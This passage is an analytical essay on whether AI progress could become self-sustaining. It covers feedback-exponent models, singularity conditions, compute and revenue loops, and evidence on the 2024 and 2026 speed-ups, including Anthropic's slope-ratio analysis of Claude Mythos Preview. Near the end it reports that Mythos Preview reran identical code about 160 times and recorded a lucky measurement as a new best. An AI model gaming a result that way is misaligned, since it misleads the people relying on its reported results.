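Feedback can matter a great deal without making acceleration self-sustaining. Burtsev illustrates this with a simulation in which x is 0 today and 1 at the limit of current methods. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys of AI researchers. The scenarios differ only in the maximum gain from feedback. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

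| Maximum gain | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

With a maximum gain of 0.5, R never exceeds a fifth of the threshold value. AGI still arrives almost three years earlier than without feedback, and superintelligence almost 22 years earlier. Feedback has a larger effect on the superintelligence date because it has more time to build up and because the remaining research is slow without it.

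In the scenario with a maximum gain of 3, R exceeds 1 only while x lies between about 0.11 and 0.30, and never by more than 6%, yet feedback cuts the wait for AGI almost in half. Most of that speedup cannot depend on R exceeding 1, because a slightly smaller maximum gain would keep R below 1 throughout and produce nearly the same history.

These dates illustrate the model and have little value as forecasts. Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he acknowledges that no direct estimates exist for them or for the hardening of the frontier. Because the limit is fixed, every acceleration in the model eventually ends. A new research method could move that limit outward and start another acceleration.

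A system that has just crossed the threshold can look ordinary for a long time. Burtsev gives an approximate formula for how fast a small advance grows when R is close to 1:

growth rate ≈ v · H · (R − 1) / (1 + v · H · R · τ).

Here v is the current speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. His baseline starts with v = 1/24 a year and H = 2, and he sets τ at half a year. If R were 1.1, the advance would grow by about 0.8% a year and take 87 years to double. No current capability measure could detect an acceleration that small. The simulated AI industry would be above the threshold, but its capability curve would look like that of an industry just below it.

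The delay matters more when progress is fast. However much compute a developer adds, an advance can grow by at most a factor of R during each delay. With R = 2 and a six-month delay, it can grow at most fourfold per year. To go faster, the developer would have to shorten the delay or raise R.

### The exponent depends on the scale

Changing the scale changes the exponent, but some changes leave the threshold in place. If J = I^k for some positive k, then J has the exponent

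1 + (p − 1) / k.

An exponent of 1.2 on the original scale becomes 1.4 if the new measure is the square root of the old one, and 1.1 if the new measure is its square. All three exponents are above 1, and an exponent below 1 likewise stays below 1.

A logarithmic scale moves the threshold. With x = ln I and constant inputs, a 1% rise in x changes the speed of progress in x by (p − 1) · x per cent. If p is 1.1, this change exceeds 1% only when x is above 10, or I is above about 22,000. Until then, the growth rate of I rises while the growth rate of x falls, even though both describe the same system. On the logarithmic scale, the curve bends upward if p is above 1 and downward if p is below 1, and the usual test of whether an exponent exceeds 1 gives the wrong answer.

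Adding a constant to every score can also mislead. Suppose p is 0.8 and I currently equals 1. Adding 1 to every score raises the measured exponent at that point to 1.6, though nothing about the AI system or its development has changed. This problem can affect the Epoch Capabilities Index because its zero is arbitrary. The example also contradicts Jafari and colleagues, who treat this kind of shift as harmless and state that their exponent stays the same under any rescaling of the underlying test losses that preserves their order.

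Researchers have no agreed scale of intelligence, and they cannot derive one from the growth of inputs. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), exponential growth in effective compute could lead to linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is easier to work with than capability because it has a natural zero and a clear unit, so economists have good reason to state the threshold in terms of A. But capability may grow more slowly than A.

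### Would capability ever reach infinity?

When p is above 1 and a is constant, the equation dI/dt = a · I^p makes I infinite at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Nobody expects a real AI system to become infinitely capable, but the date would indicate roughly when the equation must stop being accurate.

Jafari and colleagues state conditions for such a singularity. Their first theorem covers progress that is at least as fast as a₀ · I^p, for some p above 1 and positive constant a₀. Capability then becomes infinite no later than

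I(0)^(1−p) / (a₀ · (p − 1)).

In the worked example, p is 2, a₀ is 1 and capability at the freeze is 0.5, so the formula correctly gives two years. The theorem also covers systems that start below the level at which this fast growth begins, but its formula fails for them. If fast growth began at I = 1 in the same example, the formula would put the singularity one year before the freeze. The theorem would also need the assumption that capability reaches that level.

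The paper's second theorem correctly states that capability cannot become infinite in finite time if p is at most 1 and outside inputs stay below some fixed limit. The theorem needs that limit, but a later case study in the paper drops it, claiming that capability stays finite when p is at most 1 even if outside inputs go to infinity. The curve 1/(T − t) is a counterexample, since it fits p = 1 with inputs of 1/(T − t) and becomes infinite at T.

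Ord raises a more basic objection to these singularities. In the equation, every improvement in AI immediately speeds up research, but a real developer must first design, train and test the next system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can pass before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however strong the feedback.

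Ord's theorem gives the two conditions for a singularity. Generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up to an unlimited total. Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and thereby double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year, and so on, their total duration would have no limit, and a singularity could not occur.

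A minimum generation time removes the singularity from the worked example, but growth is still very fast. Suppose p is 2, a is 1, and the speed of research changes only every six months, when a new system arrives. Starting from 0.5, capability would be 1.8 after two years, the point at which the original equation reaches infinity. It would be 9.6 after three years, about 1,600 after four and 1.3 million after four and a half. The delay postpones the explosion by a year or two, which would be valuable time, but the growth rate still rises without limit in this model.

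Ord's argument therefore counts against a literal singularity, but not against the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. It also shows that the two are easy to confuse. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never produce a singularity, even if the pattern continued indefinitely.

Ord's argument also limits what an estimate of p can establish. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on how feedback and generation times behave at every future level of capability, but a measurement covers only the levels that AI systems have already reached. Ord considers an exponent above 1 to be evidence for an explosion, but it cannot confirm one without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. By the same reasoning, an exponent below 1 today cannot rule one out.

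Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up at first, as AI took over more research and shortened the generation time. Once that time could shrink no further, growth would continue at a high but constant rate, and it would eventually slow as the remaining improvements ran out. He warns that a constant speed-up could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, society would face a decade's worth of progress every year.

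## Is the growth of compute really independent of AI progress?

Whether compute growth is exogenous depends on whether we consider one company, the AI industry or the whole economy. Suppose an impressive new model from one company persuades investors to fund its rival, and the rival buys chips with the money. This growth in compute is exogenous to the rival, because its own AI systems did not cause it. Within the AI industry as a whole, it is part of a feedback loop, since better AI led to more compute, which will lead to better AI again. If a chip company then uses AI to design a faster chip, the gain comes from outside the AI industry but is still endogenous to the wider economy, because AI helped produce it.

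A feedback exponent measured with compute held fixed describes only the software loop. It can be below 1 even if a wider loop, in which AI progress also brings in more compute, is strong enough to sustain acceleration.

### Loops that run through compute

The most visible of these loops is financial. A more capable model brings in revenue and raises investors' expectations, and the developer spends the resulting money on chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. How long this takes depends on how the developer gets the chips. Renting spare capacity might take weeks, while building a data centre probably takes a year or more, and the developer then still has to train a model. Investors can also pay for compute because they expect progress, so the extra compute may arrive before that progress does.

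A second loop runs through chip technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, so a weak form of this loop is older than modern AI. AI could strengthen it by taking over research at chip designers and manufacturers. In the third loop, AI and robots would build and run the chip factories, and eventually mine the raw materials.

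*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, compares these two hardware loops with the software loop and gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI does all the relevant work. The odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room to raise effective compute |
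|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The loops that Forethought thinks most likely to sustain acceleration are therefore also the slowest. Forethought gives chip production high odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials last. For chip technology, it cites past progress, in which each doubling of research inputs came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Much of that input was physical, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less.

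Some delays are much longer than the table suggests. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, would take decades. New power stations and grid connections often take years.

These delays limit what each loop can explain. If each trip around a loop doubles the effect of an earlier advance, the effect can grow 16-fold a year with a three-month delay, but only 26% a year with a three-year delay. Feedback through chip factories therefore cannot explain a jump in AI progress that appears within months, although it could dominate over decades.

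### How weak loops can add up

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for explosive growth when several feedback loops operate together. Their model divides the economy into sectors, including software research, hardware research and the production of ordinary goods. Progress in one sector can raise the productivity of research in another, and higher output pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

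To apply the condition, one lists the stocks that build up over time, such as algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and estimates for each pair how much faster the first would build up if the second were 1% larger. These estimates form a matrix whose dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the stocks reinforce one another as a group. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition to three terms for an AI developer or an economy. Three of the elasticities are the same as in the single-loop threshold: s for the effect of existing algorithms on discovery, u for that of AI capability on discovery, and c for that of better algorithms on capability. Three more describe the economic loops:

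- y is the effect of AI capability on revenue, or on GDP if the model describes a whole economy.
- τ is the combined effect of training compute and data on capability.
- e is the combined effect on discovery of the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if

u · c / (1 − s) + y · τ + c · y · e / (1 − s) > 1.

The first term is the software loop, the second is the loop through compute and data bought for training, and the third is the loop through compute bought for research. The formula assumes that s and the second term are each below 1, because either would otherwise produce acceleration by itself. It also assumes that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to revenue.

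If s = 0, u = 0.6, c = 1, y = 0.25, τ = 1 and e = 0.8, the software loop contributes 0.6, training purchases 0.25 and research purchases 0.2. These contributions sum to 1.05, although each is below 1.

To see why this produces acceleration, suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 3.17% and both stocks of compute rise by 1%. Capability then rises by 4.17% (data counts as part of training compute here). The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency rises by 0.6 × 4.17% + 0.8 × 1%, or 3.30%, and the yearly addition to compute rises by 0.25 × 4.17%, or 1.04%. Each of these percentages is about 1.042 times the percentage increase in the corresponding stock, so the growth rates rise too. This ratio is the dominant eigenvalue.

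The next table shows how fast algorithmic efficiency would grow if some of the loops stopped operating. It starts with algorithmic efficiency tripling every year (a growth rate of 1.10 in natural-log units) and compute growing by 39% a year.

| What happens to compute | Sum of active loops | Growth rate at start | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute stays fixed | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
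| Revenue buys training compute only | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Revenue buys training and research compute | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.48 |

Two people could describe the last row in ways that seem to conflict but are both correct. One could say that progress depends on growing compute, as the first row proves. The other could say that AI is driving its own acceleration, since nothing outside the system is growing. They disagree only about whether to count the purchase of compute as part of the system.

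A sum this close to 1 produces only a slow explosion, in which the equations take 39 years to reach infinity. The sum depends heavily on how much extra compute a developer buys when its revenue rises. If a 1% rise in revenue increased compute purchases by only 0.5%, the two economic terms would halve and the sum would drop to 0.83. Enthusiastic investors could instead push the increase in purchases to 1.5%, which would raise the sum to about 1.28.

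### What revenue and spending reveal

AI laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI data cited by Cunningham and colleagues, with Anthropic a notable outlier. The stock of AI chips has grown at nearly the same rate, but they report that outside investment, rather than current revenue, finances most of the laboratories' spending.

Compute growth can still depend on AI progress when outside investors fund it. If they invest because recent models impressed them, AI progress still caused the purchase, but much of the cause lies elsewhere if they invest because interest rates are low or they fear missing out on a boom. Total spending cannot separate these motives, so Cunningham and colleagues want data on how capability affects the cost of borrowing or selling shares. They suggest measuring how a gain in capability changes a lab's whole budget, including the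 money it can raise.

More compute also raises revenue. More chips let a company train better models and serve more customers, so compute and revenue would grow together even if investors ignored revenue. The order of events doesn't show which caused which either, since investors may buy compute because they expect progress.

A rough calculation shows how strong the loop through training purchases could be. If capability caused all the growth in revenue, and revenue triples each year while the best ECI score rises by 14 points, then each point raises revenue by 0.078 log units. At 6.5 points per log unit of training compute, y · τ would be about 0.51. With the lower estimate from Ho and colleagues' same-recipe comparisons, it would be about 0.27.

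These figures make the 0.25 in the illustration plausible. But the assumption behind them is generous, because customers are still discovering what existing models can do, so revenue would grow even if AI progress stopped. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out data, and including it would make the loop stronger. The calculation suggests only that the loop might be too strong to ignore.

The same loop is far weaker across the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If ECI kept rising by 14 points a year, y · τ would be about 0.001, several hundred times smaller than for the laboratories.

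The gap arises mainly because AI companies can grow by attracting money that people would otherwise have spent or invested elsewhere. This can pay for a great deal of compute without making the economy much larger. (GDP also understates AI's value to users: Brynjolfsson and others estimate that consumers gain substantially more from AI chatbots than the companies earn. The companies cannot buy chips with that benefit unless they find a way to charge for it.)

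### Will compute growth hit its limits first?

One view is that compute drives progress separately from AI and will run into limits of power, capital and GDP. Chips improved for decades before AI could contribute much to their design, and investors could become unwilling to pay for more of them. Spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy for long. If it began at 1% of a country's output and tripled every year while output stood still, it would exceed total output early in the fifth year. After that, compute could grow only as fast as the economy expanded and chips became cheaper. Forethought estimates that chip technology can improve only about 100-fold within the current paradigm.

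Growth could slow well before then. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of $85 billion in American data-centre projects cancelled over three years. They also note that even minor obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue growth, and with it the money for further scaling. The second point relies on the revenue loop, because if compute were fully independent of AI progress, a delayed release would not affect how many chips a developer could buy.

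On the opposing view, compute growth is part of a slower, wider feedback loop that could push back some of the limits. AI that raised output across the economy would increase the available capital. AI that improved chip design would make each dollar buy more compute, and robots could build more factories and power plants. Forethought gives a 75% chance that software and chip technology together could sustain acceleration, and 90% for all three of its feedback loops. In one of its scenarios with all three loops, AI progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and only later becomes extremely fast, so an observer might see only ordinary compute growth for years.

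Davidson and colleagues estimate that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that a share of 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold for explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware research. In one simulation where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years.

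The 13% figure is surprisingly low because the basic model assumes that abundant AI work can make up for slow progress on tasks that only people can do. But a chip factory that automates its design work may still have to wait for electricians. The economists accept that such bottlenecks weaken the feedback, and show that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. The main unknown is then how fast automation will proceed. The six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out, so it is poor evidence about when an explosion might occur. Forethought's odds don't provide independent support either, because Davidson works there.

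The evidence fits the first view better for the next few years, but the second could still prove right in the longer term. Today's revenue loop mostly redirects money towards AI, which can continue only until investors or the economy run short. For the wider feedback to take over, AI would have to substantially raise output or cut the cost of producing compute before then. The executives' survey shows little sign of this so far, although it would probably miss an early speed-up confined to chip research.

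### What an analyst has to specify

An analyst who calls an acceleration "exogenous" therefore has to say which feedback loops are external, and whether they are external to one company, the AI industry or the world economy. The analyst should also say which inputs are treated as given, because holding training compute fixed while research compute grows removes only one of the two economic terms.

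Whether compute growth is independent of AI progress also depends on the time span. Over six months, a developer's supply of chips may depend almost entirely on contracts it has already signed, so a study of the software loop can reasonably treat compute as given. Over five years, that supply will depend partly on how good the developer's models turn out to be.

Finally, the analyst needs a reason to think that the compute would have arrived even if AI had progressed more slowly. A contract signed before a new model existed rules out that model's revenue as the cause, but investors may have signed because they expected that revenue. A sudden change in supply unrelated to AI, such as one caused by an earthquake at a chip factory, would be much better evidence.

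## What caused the speed-ups seen in 2024 and 2026?

The pace of AI progress seemed to about double in 2024 and again in early 2026. Both times, compute was growing and AI systems were becoming more useful to researchers, so the rate of progress alone could not show the cause. Analysts also had to consider when each speed-up began, which kinds of model it affected, what the researchers involved remembered, and how later models scored. This evidence suggests fairly clearly that the 2024 speed-up was not caused by AI accelerating its own development. The evidence for 2026 suggests the same, but much of it comes from one company's own statements.

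### How to fit a break

The 2024 speed-up is a bend in the record of best ECI scores. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only those that set a new best score, which left 17 points. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date τ:

score = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. A computer fitted the best pair of lines for each of 5,000 possible break dates. The total squared error was smallest for 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85.

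A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit but penalise every extra number. The bent line had 13.5 times the support of the straight line on AIC and 5.7 times on BIC. These figures probably overstate its advantage a little, because searching thousands of dates for where to put the bend gives the line more freedom than the penalty for a single extra number accounts for.

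Epoch AI also repeated the fit on random resamples of the data. The 90% interval was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up, and the interval for its date was March 2023 to August 2024. Progress probably sped up, but the size and timing of the speed-up are quite uncertain.

Part of the 2024 speed-up comes from a lull just before it. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best score was only 127.3. The lull may be partly measurement error, because Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's score runs from 115 to 133. Even so, when an unusually strong model is followed by a year of little progress, the next year will look fast regardless of what causes its progress.

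### How quickly a test can detect a speed-up

To find out how well such tests work, Ho and colleagues simulated histories of AI progress with known accelerations. In each one, the models' true capabilities rose steadily and then suddenly rose two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant pace. The researchers generated noisy benchmark scores from these histories, estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted a trend line with a break. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a set threshold.

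With an ordinary amount of noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up together. It detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise had a much larger effect on detection time, which increased about fourfold when the researchers raised noise from half the ordinary level to four times that level. Detection was also 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

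This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. The rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54% across settings. Suppose an analyst initially believes there is a 10% chance that progress has recently accelerated. At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm would raise that chance to only 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

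The April 2024 break in the real data had a ratio of 1.95, just below the twofold threshold, so the test would not have flagged the most discussed acceleration in the field.

Time horizons also give some support for a speed-up. In its original paper on the measure, METR noted that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four during 2024, a speed-up of 75%, compared with the 40% that Epoch AI found. The two measures use different tasks but cover many of the same models, so a few unusually good releases would steepen both trends.

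### Why reasoning models are the best explanation for 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) went beyond testing for a single break in the trend and compared eight curve shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, measured its prediction errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. A curve that bends only to fit noise in past data predicts later results poorly.

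On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The split by model type also benefited from hindsight, because by 2026 it was already known which change to look for.

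WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. On that test a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers had not targeted with reinforcement learning. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This pattern fits a new training method that needs checkable answers, because such a method would help some tasks much more than others. If AI assistance had sped up research in general, WeirdML scores should probably have accelerated too. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test could have missed a real acceleration.

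This explanation can still be right even though OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's break date. The two lines Epoch AI fitted have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jump and then also rise faster, the best-fitting lines must bend before the jump to reach the new level in time. With Epoch AI's slopes, a one-off gain of about 3 points in September would put the bend roughly in April. The break in METR's data comes in October, right after the first reasoning models appeared.

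The timing of the 2024 speed-up is the strongest reason to doubt that AI feedback caused it. Developers did the research for the new models in 2023 and the first half of 2024, when the best AI help they had came from versions of GPT-4 and its rivals. METR measured the time horizons of the GPT-4 models from that period at 5 to 9 minutes. Such models could complete lines of code and answer questions, but it is hard to see how they could have nearly doubled the pace of a whole field.

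This argument covers only the start of the speed-up. AI may well have contributed to the fast progress that followed, particularly from 2025 onwards. The linear rise in ECI since September 2024 does not rule this out, because a growing contribution from AI could have offset a shrinking contribution from another source.

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, compute and human research both contributed. People discovered that reinforcement learning and long reasoning worked very well together, and developers could then scale up the compute for both very quickly from a small base. Both the discovery and the extra compute came from outside any AI feedback loop, so a burst of progress without such feedback need not come from compute alone.

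### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a long report on its tests, introduced a measure of acceleration called the slope ratio.

It uses Anthropic's own version of ECI, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and tests connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

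To calculate the ratio, Anthropic took the best-scoring setting of each of its own models and dropped any model that did not improve on its predecessors. It then fitted two connected lines and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Epoch AI estimated the break date from the data, but Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

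The range is this wide mostly because of the length of the later period. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the next release, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line fitted to the earlier models, which had a slope of 13.6 points a year. That surplus adds about 35 points to the yearly pace if it is spread over two months, but only 5.8 if it is spread over a full year. The surplus is therefore more informative than the ratio, and it means that Mythos Preview arrived about five months earlier than expected from that line.

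Anthropic checked whether the bend remained after removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the scores as they would have looked at each earlier release, in case every new model seems like a break when it first appears. The bend remained, but its size varied considerably with the data and method. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty.

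Most importantly, the bend comes from a single model. The simulations by Ho and colleagues relied on a steady supply of new models from many developers to detect a speed-up quickly, while Anthropic's trend line has fewer than ten points.

### Why Anthropic credited human research

Anthropic accepted that the bend was real and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its research.

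Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave external reviewers some additional information.

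The interviews are good evidence about where the main ideas came from but weaker evidence about how much AI sped up the work. Suppose AI tools let every researcher run experiments 20% faster. Researchers could still truthfully say that no AI system had made their discoveries, yet all the discoveries would arrive sooner. To measure that effect, Anthropic would need to know how long the same work would have taken without the tools, which even the researchers can only guess. AI can also speed up progress without helping any researcher directly. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data generated by other models, and better models can presumably generate better data.

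Second, Anthropic pointed out that the slope reflects past development. If AI helped to build Mythos Preview, the help came from earlier models, and any contribution from Mythos Preview itself could appear only in its successors.

The third argument was that overall progress speeds up by less than individual productivity does. In an internal survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But research also needs compute to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly another tenfold to double the pace of progress.

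That estimate implies a very low elasticity. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles progress, the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, instead estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.75-fold. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.40, at which a productivity gain of 5.6-fold would be enough for a doubling. Whether Anthropic was far from its threshold or quite close to it therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured well. (Both estimates strengthen the timing argument about 2024. To explain that speed-up alone, AI would have had to multiply researchers' productivity 4.6-fold on Greenblatt's figure or 26-fold on Anthropic's.)

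Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first appeared or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it examined only positive claims, so it could have caught exaggerated claims but not overlooked contributions.

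Outsiders could check some of this. Anyone can apply the slope-ratio method to public benchmark scores, and METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before its release. In another external test, the model had to rediscover the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project. Mythos Preview found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work, though they warned that the task was unusually easy to verify. These results show that the model was a better researcher than its predecessor, but not why. The interviews and most of the internal benchmark scores are not public.

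### Other explanations for the jump

None of Anthropic's four reasons addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, a larger training run. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as the Opus models, which suggests that it is much larger. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each natural-log unit of training compute adds 6.5 ECI points. At that rate, 2.4 times the usual compute would produce the whole 5.8-point surplus. At the lower rate from Ho and colleagues' same-recipe comparisons, it would take roughly five times the usual compute. AECI points may not match ECI points exactly, and price is a poor guide to training compute. Still, an unusually large training run could plausibly explain the entire jump, and Anthropic has not published the training compute figure that would settle the matter.

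Anthropic may also have been catching up. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 on the public ECI, four points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month. A company that is behind can improve unusually fast by adopting methods its rivals have already found. Since Anthropic's trend line contains only its own models, catching up would bend the line even if the industry moved no faster. Epoch AI's industry-wide record shows no comparable bend in 2026.

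The choice of benchmarks could also have enlarged the jump. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to do better than their overall capability predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so an index with more coding tests would rate them higher. The method also has no natural way to weight the tests, so a benchmark split into two similar halves counts twice. With hundreds of internal benchmarks, such accidental weighting could affect the result, and a developer is likely to build more tests for the skills it is trying hardest to improve.

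Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) that it beat Opus 4.6 and the leading OpenAI and Google models on several important benchmarks. But according to its system card, Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, well within the margin of error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this as confirmation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the surplus came from Mythos Preview's extra size.

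That reading is reasonable, because if all of Anthropic's research had become twice as fast, both models should have benefited. It isn't conclusive, because some algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, so the same discovery could have improved Mythos Preview a lot and Opus 4.7 only a little. Opus 4.7 is also weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version of Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out.

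The models of the following months provide a better test. If the jump in April came from a single large training run, scores should have settled back into their old pace. If Anthropic's research had become permanently faster, they should have kept climbing steeply. Mythos Preview scored roughly 161 on Anthropic's April chart, and simple extrapolation from there gives four predictions for 24 July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5:

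| Course of progress after April | Best AECI score expected on 24 July |
|---|---|
| Return to the old trend line | 159 |
| Surplus kept, old pace resumed | 165 |
| New pace of 28.8 points a year | 170 |
| New pace of 67.4 points a year | 181 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the model 162.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3. This was nominally the highest score Anthropic had recorded, but its larger model Claude Mythos 5 was almost level at 161.3. These scores are consistent with both versions of the old pace but with neither version of the new one. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic recalculates the scale for each report and the April figure comes from a chart. Still, only a sizeable error would make the scores consistent with the idea that the pace of progress had permanently doubled in April.

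### The criterion of a twofold acceleration

Anthropic cares about the cause of the speed-up because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to require stronger precautions. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

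The second route counts only acceleration that AI causes. Anthropic says its overall pace also depends on the number of staff, their tools and their compute, so a threshold based on that pace could be crossed without a feedback loop. It first checks the AECI trend. If the trend shows no acceleration, Anthropic is reasonably confident that AI has not caused any. If the trend shows acceleration, the company looks for the cause.

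The second half of this rule is sound. A break in the trend can show that progress changed pace, roughly when, and within wide limits by how much, but identifying the cause takes other evidence. The first half is less reliable. Suppose slower growth in compute would have cut Anthropic's pace from 14 points a year to 7, but AI assistance doubled it back to 14. The trend line would have stayed straight even though AI had caused the twofold acceleration that the policy is meant to catch. To rule this out, an analyst would have to know that the contribution from other inputs had not fallen.

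AI could double the pace of progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining, if the feedback exponent is below 1. With an exponent above 1, the acceleration would be self-sustaining even though AI could barely change the pace at first.

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Automated research tasks used to provide firmer evidence, since a model that failed them could hardly transform AI research. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all of them, so Anthropic no longer relied on the results. It instead based its conclusion mainly on the experience of its staff, who found that the model was nowhere near able to replace them, especially the senior ones. In one example, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of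 which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one lucky result as a new best.

Later models did not change the conclusion. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and the model's AECI score was on the old trend. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above that trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as another change in slope, but called the evidence inconclusive.

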